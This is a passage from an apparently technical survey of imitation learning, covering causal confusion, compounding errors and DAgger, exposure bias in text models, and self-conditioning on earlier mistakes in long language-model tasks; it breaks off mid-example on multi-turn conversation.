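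Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and the driver repeats the previous action on 950 of them. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 95 percent of the steps correctly. It gets wrong only the 50 steps on which the driver moved off or began to brake. A second policy uses the traffic light but misreads it on 8 percent of frames, so it scores 92 percent. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would pick the first. But if both are braking at a red light and it turns green, the second policy will probably move off within a frame or two, while the first keeps repeating its own last action and stays stopped.

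Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in six simulated robot tasks, using imitators that received the robot's joint positions from the last two steps. They trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's in all six tasks, and on Hopper the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the imitator as for the demonstrator. Some of the simulated cheetahs controlled by imitators never started moving.

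One method discouraged copying by training a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and penalising the imitator when the second network succeeded. The second network also received the next action, so the penalty applied only to information about the previous action that the next one didn't already reveal. On Hopper, the imitator trained this way had about ten times the plain imitator's error in predicting the demonstrator's next action, but it earned 683 points of reward, compared with 293 for the plain imitator and 1,780 for the demonstrator. The method brought no significant gain when the input was images.

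Hiding all past steps would have been a poor remedy here. In five of the six tasks, plain imitators given two steps did better than those given one, because two positions show how fast a joint is moving.

### A dispute over the diagnosis

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures occur but reject the causal diagnosis. They attribute the failures to *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Feedback makes this difference grow. If a network brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input, so it brakes again and moves further from anything the demonstrator did.

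They argue that the imitator in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues could observe all the variables involved, including the previous state and action that produce the misleading correlation. With unlimited recordings that cover every combination of inputs, a flexible enough network would learn the demonstrator's rule exactly. In the brake-light example, a network that follows the light is wrong on every frame in which the driver starts or stops braking. Given enough of those frames, it can reduce its remaining error only by watching the pedestrian. On this view, the network that copies the light is an imperfect predictor whose few mistakes fall on the frames that matter most.

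Spencer and colleagues also ran plain imitation on seven standard tasks, with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found the problem, the extra input made almost no difference (−105 with it, −108 without it, −100 for the demonstrator). On a two-legged walking robot, the extra input lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, but scores varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. Spencer and colleagues suspect that weak optimisation and unsuitable networks caused some of the earlier failures. That seems plausible for the planted cues, since some of the imitators in the original experiments caught up when they had many more demonstrations.

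The two diagnoses lead to different advice about data. If the trouble is causal confusion, more recordings of the same kind leave the link between cue and action intact, and someone has to break it. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- If the network is capable of representing the demonstrator's rule, the answer is to collect as much data as possible.
- If it isn't, but the demonstrator sometimes visits every situation the imitator will reach, a simulator can show where the imitator goes. Training can then give more weight to recordings of those situations, without any new questions to the demonstrator.
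- If it isn't, and the demonstrator never visits some of those situations, someone has to ask the demonstrator again.

The rise in inertia failures with more data is not decisive evidence against Spencer and colleagues. The 100 hours of data came from a single simulated town and mostly repeated a few behaviours, so they fell well short of the coverage that Spencer and colleagues assume. Covariate shift can also explain why extra inputs hurt. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that each added variable spreads the training data more thinly, which makes an unfamiliar combination more likely on the road.

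Both readings predict that asking the demonstrator again will help, but for different reasons. In de Haan and colleagues' account, the answers show which inputs matter, so a few well-chosen questions should be enough. In Spencer and colleagues' account, the answers supply correct actions for situations missing from the recordings, which could take many more. The results of Wen and colleagues don't fit either account neatly. On Hopper, the reward reached 978 after 100 rounds of questions with DAgger and only 1,120 after 1,000. On the walking robot, it reached 701 after 100 rounds and 2,170 after 1,000.

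Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden cause would do harm even with unlimited data, which narrows the disagreement. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hidden causes from misleading cues that the imitator can see. A brake light is a visible misleading cue, while a horn that the human driver hears but the camera misses is a hidden cause, like the prize's position in the two-box game.

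Pfrommer and colleagues found a way to intervene on visible cues without querying the demonstrator further. They vary the starting state of each demonstration, check which inputs could carry information from that state to the demonstrator's actions, and give the imitator only those inputs. They tested this only on two simple simulated systems.

Spencer and colleagues are probably right about what unlimited, varied data would do when the cues are visible. But developers have limited data, and a driver's recordings contain few moments that separate the cue from the cause, so which recordings developers add matters more than how many.

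### Robots in 2025 and 2026

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives an example of choosing data this way. A real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but each movement usually appeared with a particular background colour, and the robot's choice came to depend on the colour. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the dataset, the robot succeeded 84 percent of the time. Feedback can't explain this failure, since nothing the robot did changed the background.

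In *Aero-VPA* (November 2026), Lee trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames of a demonstrator flying through simulated forests. The policy's typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. To find out why, Lee replaced individual inputs with those from other frames. Replacing the drone's last command changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The policy was repeating its last command and almost ignoring the image and the goal.

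When Lee removed the last command from the input, the policy copied the drone's measured speed instead. One round of DAgger produced the first successes, on 21 percent of missions, but a second round lowered that to 13 percent. Training that gave extra weight to the moments when the command changes didn't beat the first round either. A separate safety layer, which keeps a record of nearby obstacles and overrides dangerous commands, raised the success rate from 21 to 52 percent without retraining the policy.

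Lee tried each recipe with only one training run. The wrong cue may also not be the only problem, because the demonstrator had information that the drone lacked, and the drone's camera covers only 73 degrees. The policies sent the drone in a direction where it had no usable view in 26 to 36 percent of their decisions, compared with 4 percent of the demonstrator's. Some of the information the drone needed may have been hidden from it. If so, both sides of the dispute would expect more recordings to help little.

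*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the problem in robots that learn from corrections. A large model proposes a movement, and a human operator takes over when it goes wrong. A small module then learns to add the difference between the operator's movement and the proposal. If the module receives the proposal as an input, it can cancel the proposal exactly and then has to learn the operator's whole movement from scratch. On a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5 percent of the time. Adding a module that received the proposal lowered this to 40 percent, while adding one that received only the proposal's size raised it to 95 percent.

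Guo and colleagues argue that no amount of data removes this shortcut, because cancelling the proposal is part of the exact solution to the training problem. But they also give a more ordinary reason for the poor results: a small module can't learn a whole task from a handful of corrections. This sounds much like the explanation from Spencer and colleagues, who blame limited models and scarce data. Guo and colleagues consider the wider problem unsolved under either name, and note that no one has shown that the less demanding fixes for one cue work on another.

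Another approach is to record why the demonstrator acted. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) discusses a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside it. The robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl. To prevent this, teachers put markers on the objects that matter and say what they are attending to, and training uses this information to filter the robot's view. Robots trained this way did better than those trained with alternative methods, especially in new situations, and teachers spent less time in total.

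*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) instead used an eye tracker and trained networks to focus on the parts of the image where the human was looking. It tested this on Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, and on simulated driving. The gain over plain imitation was 179 percent larger than the next best method's in the games and 76 percent larger in driving. People sometimes look at distractions, so gaze is only a rough guide to the reasons for their actions.

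### Earlier turns in a conversation

A model may take a similar shortcut in dialogue by predicting a speaker's next turn from the speaker's earlier turns instead of the speaker's reasons. Suppose the library's clerk never reveals what other members have borrowed. A user asks about five neighbours in a row, and the clerk refuses each time. A model trained on such transcripts could predict the sixth refusal from the first five, without taking account of the members' privacy. If the user then asked when the library closes, the model might refuse that too. After a dozen harmless answers, it might also answer a question about a neighbour's books. The driving and robot studies don't test this analogy.

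The closest test is in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models on long tasks such as mazes and online shopping. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 54.4 points across eight tasks when it saw the full history, 64.9 when it saw only the last six rounds, and 68.9 when the software periodically cut the history back. As the history grew, the model paid more attention to its own earlier responses, while its attention to incoming messages stayed about the same.

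Wan and colleagues think the model uses its own earlier responses as examples to follow. This differs slightly from the library case, in which training on a human speaker's transcripts teaches the wrong cue. Their attention measurements also show only a correlation, and longer histories didn't always lower scores. On simulated household tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with the full history and 52.5 with only the last six rounds.

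## How errors grow in imitators trained on correct histories

Even an imitator with all the information it needs and no misleading cues will make occasional mistakes. If it learned only from a demonstrator who never made mistakes, each mistake puts it in a situation it wasn't trained for, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

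### One slip and every step after it

Suppose a demonstrator drives along a mountain road for T steps and always does the same thing in the same situation. In the situations the demonstrator meets, an imitator trained on recordings of the drive picks a different action with probability e at each step. Each step off the road adds a penalty of 1, and each step on the road adds 0.

Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in situations like those in the recordings. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e. In the worst case, the car leaves the road at that step and never gets back, which costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

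$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

or roughly half of T²e. The published bound is the full T²e because it treats e as an average over the steps. If the imitator makes all its mistakes at the first step, it makes one there with probability Te, and each one costs the whole trip.

If e is one in a thousand and a trip has 100 steps, the car would lose 0.1 steps on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps. If the first mistake sends the car into a ravine, the average loss is about 4.9 steps. Doubling the trip to 200 steps raises that loss to about 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much. The growth must eventually slow, since a car can't lose more steps than the trip contains.

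The ravine makes the bound tight, but a mistake needn't be irreversible to do this much damage. On an ordinary road, a driver who drifts towards the edge can steer back, but if the demonstrator never drifted, the imitator has no examples of steering back and may go off the road anyway. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) suggests reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long the effects of one mistake can last. A drive of 10,000 steps is much less dangerous if the effects of every mistake wear off within 20 steps.

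The same growth can occur when a model predicts a sequence. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item from the correct previous one, but then has to use its own previous prediction instead. With the same e and 100 items, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes instead of 0.1.

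### Correcting the imitator while it drives

One remedy is to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns the demonstrator's opening move. The second learns how the demonstrator responds after the first policy has made its move, and so on. Each policy is then used in the same kinds of situation it was trained on, but a drive of 10,000 steps would need 10,000 policies.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets a similar effect with a single policy:

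1. Train a policy on recordings of the demonstrator.
2. Let the policy perform the task. In each situation it reaches, ask the demonstrator for the right action, and record the answer without carrying it out.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat the last two steps, then keep the policy that performs best in a test.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take control some of the time. This stops a poor policy from filling the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

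The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²e with roughly uTe, where e is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches and u is the most steps that can be lost to one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover with a loss of three steps, and e is one in a thousand, the policy loses at most 0.3 steps on the 100-step trip. On the mountain road, u is close to T because even the demonstrator can't drive out of a ravine, so the guarantee is no better than before.

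The new e may also be larger than the old one, since the policy must now learn recoveries as well as ordinary driving. Bagnell says that either the learning problem becomes too hard for the policy or one of the policies produced during training does well. The proof covers only certain kinds of learner, but he reports that the method also works well with others.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the policy steered five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 situations. A policy trained only on a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed the player recovering from a mistake. Bagnell puts that policy's average at three to four falls per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never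 fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

Memorising the laps doesn't explain this result, because the plain imitator predicted held-out driving almost as well as its training data. The policy wasn't too simple for the track either, since the same kind of policy stayed on it after training with DAgger.

The recordings' omissions are clearer in a second game, Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The plain imitator often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, since no recording showed how to get away. Policies trained with DAgger got stuck in the same places during training, but they were given the correct action and learned to get out.

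### A guarantee that doesn't depend on length

For years, researchers took the T² bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), showed that recordings alone can do much better than the bound suggests. They studied training with *log-loss*, the usual objective for language models, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the recorded action. For a demonstrator who never varies, they proved that

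$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The shortfall is how much less reward the imitator earns than the demonstrator, and R is the maximum reward in an episode. The learner chooses among |Π| candidate policies using n recorded episodes, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. T does not appear in the bound, but if every step has its own reward, R grows in proportion to T, so the shortfall grows with T instead of T².

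A simplified version of the argument shows why T drops out. Suppose there are 1,000 deterministic candidate policies and 1,000 recordings. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator in more than 1 percent of episodes will match all 1,000 recordings with a probability below 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. The chance that at least one such candidate matches them all is below 5 percent. So with probability above 95 percent, every candidate that matches all the recordings also matches the demonstrator from start to finish in at least 99 percent of episodes, and it can lose at most R in each of the others. These figures are the same whether an episode has 50 steps or 500.

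This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Longer recordings give more chances to detect a wrong candidate, so the same number of recordings produces a lower error rate per step.

The result requires that the demonstrator's policy be among the candidates and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. A learner with a separate policy for each step has much more to learn, and the T² growth returns when every step carries reward.

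The guarantee is also weaker for demonstrators who vary their actions, as people do when they write, because the shortfall then shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings. If every step carries reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T², unless no single action makes much difference to the total reward. Foster and colleagues proved that questioning the demonstrator can't remove this growth in general. Under the same assumptions, questioning also can't improve the guarantee in general for demonstrators who don't vary their actions, though it can help with particular kinds of policy.

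They also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot (episodes of 50 to 500 steps) and an Atari game (50 to 300 steps). With rewards scaled so that results were comparable across lengths, longer episodes did not increase the shortfall. Simple tests with text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

The practical disagreement is mostly about the first assumption, which Bagnell called "generally far too strict". The kart game seems to fall outside it, since a simple rule that steers by adding up pixel values is unlikely to match a human player exactly. If so, training on more laps can't remove the remaining errors, and what the policy does after an error matters a great deal. Rohatgi and colleagues also found in theory that when no candidate can represent the source of the text exactly, the disadvantage of next-token prediction can grow with length. Large networks come closer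 to meeting the assumption than the policies of 2010 did, so Foster and colleagues' result is more relevant to them. But large networks can also lack the capacity or the inputs to reproduce the demonstrator, as the dispute over causal confusion showed.

### Steering by fractions of a degree

Both guarantees count an action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different. This works for tokens and button presses, but not for a steering wheel. If the demonstrator turns the wheel by 2.00 degrees and the imitator by 2.01, the actions count as different. An imitator will almost never match the angle exactly, so its error rate is about 100 percent and neither bound is informative.

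In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured the size of the difference instead. They proved that small differences can grow exponentially, even in a system where the effects of a disturbance fade on their own. In their worst case, the error in use over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the recordings, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200.

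The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart, so any corrections the imitator learns will destabilise one of them. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy either demonstrator.

This result applies to imitators that choose one action at a time as a smooth function of the current state, with any random noise distributed the same way in every state. It does not always hold for more complicated policies. One example is action chunking, in which a robot carries out a short sequence of actions before looking again. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise and can vary them in different ways in different states. Roboticists usually justify these methods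 by saying that people do the same task in several ways, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that the methods can help even when the demonstrator does the task in only one way.

In a simulation of the hard system, plain imitation drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random inputs produced larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than every learned policy, because the system settles when nothing pushes it consistently in one direction.

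Even plain imitation avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations and the demonstrator keeps the system steady. But if disturbances grow on their own, no method that relies only on recordings can rule out exponential error growth in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore argues for changing how robots act and what data people collect, because a different learning procedure can't solve the problem.

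These are worst cases, and errors can grow much less in ordinary tasks. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous controls, but it performed no worse in longer episodes.

### Training text models on their own words

Exposure bias arises because text models usually train by *teacher forcing*, in which the text so far is always real.

In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling* as a remedy. At each position, the training software randomly shows the model either the real previous token or one that the model has produced. Nearly all the tokens are real at first, and the share of the model's own tokens rises during training. This resembles DAgger, except that nobody says what should follow the model's token, so the model still has to predict the next token of the original text.

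Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the same year that this trains the model towards the wrong target. Suppose half of all letters open with "Dear Sir" and half with "Good morning". During training on a letter that opens with "Good morning", the software replaces "Good" with the model's guess, "Dear". The model is still trained to predict "morning" next, so it learns that "morning" can follow "Dear".

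Suppose half the letters in the training data open with "Dear Sir" and half with "Good morning". If half the first words a model sees in training are its own, but the second word it must predict always comes from the real letter, its best prediction after "Dear" is "Sir" with probability 75 percent and "morning" with probability 25 percent. A quarter of the letters it writes will then have a mixed-up opening. If all the first words are its own, half of its letters will. A perfect predictor trained by teacher forcing, where every first word comes from the real letter, would never mix the two.

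Huszár's objection is weaker when the right answer doesn't depend on what the model wrote before. Ross and colleagues also tried DAgger on handwritten words, with a model that read one letter at a time and used its guess for the previous letter as a clue. A wrong guess doesn't change the next letter on the page, so the original labels are still correct after a mistake. The model recognised 82 percent of letters without the clue, 83.6 percent when it trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5 percent with DAgger.

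### Measuring accumulation and recovery

Exposure bias matters only if a model's predictions get worse on its own text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured this directly. They defined the error at one position as the gap between the model's probabilities for the next token and the correct ones. If ē is the average error per token on real text and A(l) is the total error over the first l tokens when the model continues its own text, the *excess accumulated error* is

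$$\left(\frac{A(l)}{l\,\bar{e}} - 1\right) \times 100\%.$$

A value of zero means that the model predicts equally well on real text and on its own text. If the error per token is 0.02 on real text, the total error over 100 tokens should be 2. A total of 3 on the model's own text would be an excess of 50 percent.

Arora and colleagues found that errors did accumulate beyond the expected total, and that this was associated with poorer text. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, does not capture this accumulation because it is calculated only from predictions that follow real text. But the new measure requires the correct probabilities after model-written text, which are unknown, so another language model has to estimate them.

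*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, which also tested models on shuffled text, compared what a model writes after a passage by a person with what it writes after a passage of its own. If exposure bias is serious, the model should write much better after the person's passage, and the difference should widen as the passage gets longer. Automatic measures and human judges were used to compare the continuations for quality, diversity and consistency. The differences were small and did not seem to grow with the length of the passage.

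The two results can both be true, since a model can drift from the reference probabilities without writing noticeably worse. Both concern open-ended text written by models much weaker than today's. A model can easily recover from an error in a story because many continuations are acceptable, but it doesn't have that freedom in a calculation that uses an earlier wrong figure.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

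In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used the standard arithmetic of exposure bias to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1 percent, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004 percent chance of being entirely right.

This is the mountain road again, with every mistake sending the car into the ravine. The formula also assumes that each token carries the same risk and that the errors are independent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject both of these assumptions. They cite a measurement in which only about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and propose a formula with two error rates:

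$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here k is the number of key tokens, such as those in factual claims and logical steps. The other tokens follow mainly from grammar and the surrounding words, so their error rate approaches zero as the text gets longer.

The benefit depends on how fast k grows with n. If 9 percent of tokens are key, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and the rest are always right, a 1,000-token output is correct 40 percent of the time and a 10,000-token output only about 0.01 percent of the time. The decline is still exponential, but slower. If k instead grows with the square root of n, the success rates are about 73 percent at 1,000 tokens and 37 percent at 10,000. Arbuzov and colleagues favour this kind of slower growth because, they argue, even a long argument needs a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge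 that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The 9 percent figure is a fixed share of tokens, so taken alone it supports the slower exponential decline.

They also point to majority voting. Having a model solve a mathematics problem several times and taking the most common answer raises accuracy on one well-known test by 17.9 points. They argue that this couldn't happen if errors compounded uniformly. But independent errors would also scatter the wrong answers and leave the right one as the most common, so the gain doesn't count against LeCun's formula.

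A stronger objection is that models correct themselves, and the formula has no term for that. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability 1 percent at each token, and once off track it recovers with probability 10 percent at each token. The share of tokens it writes while off track then settles at about 9 percent, however long the text. Each mistake lasts ten tokens on average, so the total number of off-track tokens grows in proportion to length, as DAgger's guarantee does when u is small.

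LeCun's formula is right for tasks in which one wrong token ruins the output beyond repair. Few tasks are like that when a model can check its work, and models now write coherent text over many pages, which they could not do if errors were uniform and uncorrectable. Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar view from theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The accumulated error has an upper limit when tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, but a lower limit when they depend on one another throughout the text. Occasional corrections by a perfect checker can reduce the accumulated error.

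### Where the mismatch still shows

*Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2025) tests models trained to turn noisy speech into clean speech one step at a time. Word error rates were measured by comparing transcripts of the output with transcripts of the original clean recordings. With one way of encoding sound, the error rate was 18 percent when the model was given the correct previous tokens and 37.5 percent when it had to use its own. With another, it rose from 27 to 56 percent. These encodings need several tokens for each moment of sound, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong.

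Della Libera and colleagues greatly reduced the gap by turning off teacher forcing for the last five passes through the training data. The two error rates fell to 24 and 32 percent. As with handwriting, the right answer at each moment depends mainly on the recording, which may explain why training on the model's own output worked here despite Huszár's objection.

For text, the problem comes up most often in distillation, where a small model (the student) learns to match a large one (the teacher). In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied small models that answer questions about images. They found that the accumulated gap between student and teacher widened faster when the student continued its own text than when it continued text from the training data.

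Their remedy has the student propose four possible next tokens at each position in the real text, then trains its predictions after each one to match the teacher's. Unlike scheduled sampling, this gives the student a target suited to its own token, but the student trains only on text that differs from the original by one token. Together with a change in how the student learns to process images, this improved scores by 2.6 percent relative to ordinary distillation.

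On-policy distillation covers longer departures from correct histories. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, note that it reduces the mismatch but slows training, because the student must first generate the text. The student also sees its own mistakes in the history, which can make further mistakes more likely even when it has seen such histories before.

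## Language models that read their own mistakes in long tasks

When a language model works through a long task, it reads its own earlier answers, some of which are wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether reading those wrong answers causes more mistakes. Such an effect would be like exposure bias, but with whole answers instead of single tokens.

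The task is to keep a running total. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the user names one or more of the words, and the model adds their numbers to the total. If *alarm* is worth 88 and *coach* is worth −31, the total after both is 57. If *doubt* (−64) and *cable* (−32) come next, the total is −39.

When an agent fails at a realistic job such as booking a flight, it is hard to tell whether it chose the wrong steps, lacked some knowledge or carried out a good plan badly. In the bookkeeping task, the user supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so any failure is one of execution. Models were also nearly perfect at each operation in isolation, whether looking up numbers or adding pairs of them.

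Sinha and colleagues first had models answer without reasoning, with one word per turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

A small, constant error rate can produce a fall like this, by the arithmetic LeCun used. At 95.5 percent accuracy per turn, about half of all runs would contain a mistake by turn 15. To see whether accuracy was changing, Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. They counted an answer as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a constant error rate, this score should stay level, but it fell as the task went on.

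### Planting mistakes in the history

One possible reason is length, since models often make worse use of long inputs, whatever they contain. The other is *self-conditioning*, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier ones.

We would expect a good predictor to self-condition. Suppose that 95 percent of the bookkeepers in the training data get 99 percent of their totals right, and the rest are careless and get only 60 percent right. At the start of a new transcript, a predictor should give the next total a 97 percent chance of being right. If that total is wrong, the odds are about two to one that the bookkeeper is careless, and the chance that the next total is right falls to 73 percent. If that one is wrong too, the chance falls to 60 percent.

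If the model is writing the totals, these predictions determine how often it makes mistakes. As in the bandit, the model treats its own actions as evidence about a hidden variable, here the bookkeeper's competence. Under the intervention formula, its own mistakes would not count as evidence about the bookkeeper, and the figure would stay at 97 percent. Unlike in the bandit, where believing in the wrong arm doesn't make that arm pay out, a model that predicts a careless bookkeeper makes more mistakes in the totals it writes.

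To separate the effect of self-conditioning from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any drop in accuracy since the first turn is due to length. Any further drop when the history contains errors is due to those errors, because the number of turns is the same.

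Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agents and estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks). These estimates rest on judgement, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be imitating its own history or may just not have found a better approach.

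### Size, reasoning and shorter histories

The effect of length largely disappeared in larger models. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors in that history rose, and self-conditioning grew stronger with model size. This fits the explanation from prediction, since a larger model is better at inferring from a transcript what kind of writer produced it.

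Reasoning before answering made the biggest difference. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none was. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. They also suggest that the model handles each turn more independently because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning they inspected did not refer to the models' earlier answers.

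Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning. The comparison isn't clean, though, because their histories also contained planted faulty reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues then told models to check the previous total before each update and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks. Telling models to ignore their earlier answers may work no better. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a small model answering questions about videos scored 58.0 percent normally and 54.7 percent with this instruction.

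Training on planted mistakes doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to correct planted mistakes did not learn to correct their own, even when the planted ones covered a plausible range of model mistakes.

A sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns, helped Gemma 3 12B last longer, and smaller windows helped more. But this works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In other tasks, a sliding window could drop an important instruction that the user gave in the first message.

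### Mistakes that a fresh start cannot fix

The shortest possible window gives the model no history at all. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this on two puzzles, with the winning strategy written into the prompt. For each move, they started a new session that showed the model only the current position. This usually worked better than having the model write the whole solution at once, but the model could not recover from a wrong move, a problem they call the *no-recovery bottleneck*.

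The bottleneck matters most when errors are concentrated in a few steps. In Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, OpenAI's o4-mini almost always got most moves right, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting among repeated attempts doesn't help on those moves. If a model picks the right move 40 percent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, a majority of 25 votes is right only about 15 percent of the time.

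Pushkin and Abbé's remedy restores a little context when repeated attempts at a move disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current and recent positions. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles of up to 195 moves, while generating each move in isolation failed beyond 143. The method uses the helpful side of self-conditioning. GPT-5.2, for example, stayed accurate over the eight moves if the first was right.

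A model's history can also preserve one mistake without causing new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, add two numbers, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The model's answers stayed in its history.

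Over 20 runs and 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong, and its sums showed no clear rise in errors. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2 percent of steps in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. The model was missing codes it had last seen 150 or more records earlier, and mistaking new codes for old ones. It did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 records back. A single score for the whole task would have hidden these differences.

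Serval then changed one of the model's past counts to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. Each later count would be right under Sinha and colleagues' turn score, because each adds one to the count before it. So an error can persist for a hundred steps without the model becoming more likely to make new errors.

When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. The reminder came from software that already knew the answer, which a real deployment may not have. By contrast, irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in every run, and repeating the rules led to errors in recognising codes within 25 steps in all eight runs that tested it.

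Outside such puzzles, a mistake may remain in the environment as well as in the transcript. If an agent has saved a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, deleting that step from the transcript doesn't correct the spreadsheet. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the planted-error tests had no environment where an error could remain. As the title indicates, an agent can do worse when software removes an error from its history but not from the environment.

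### Wrong turns in conversation

Users often explain what they want bit by bit, so a model that answers too early has to guess the rest. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses 2 every 15 minutes.

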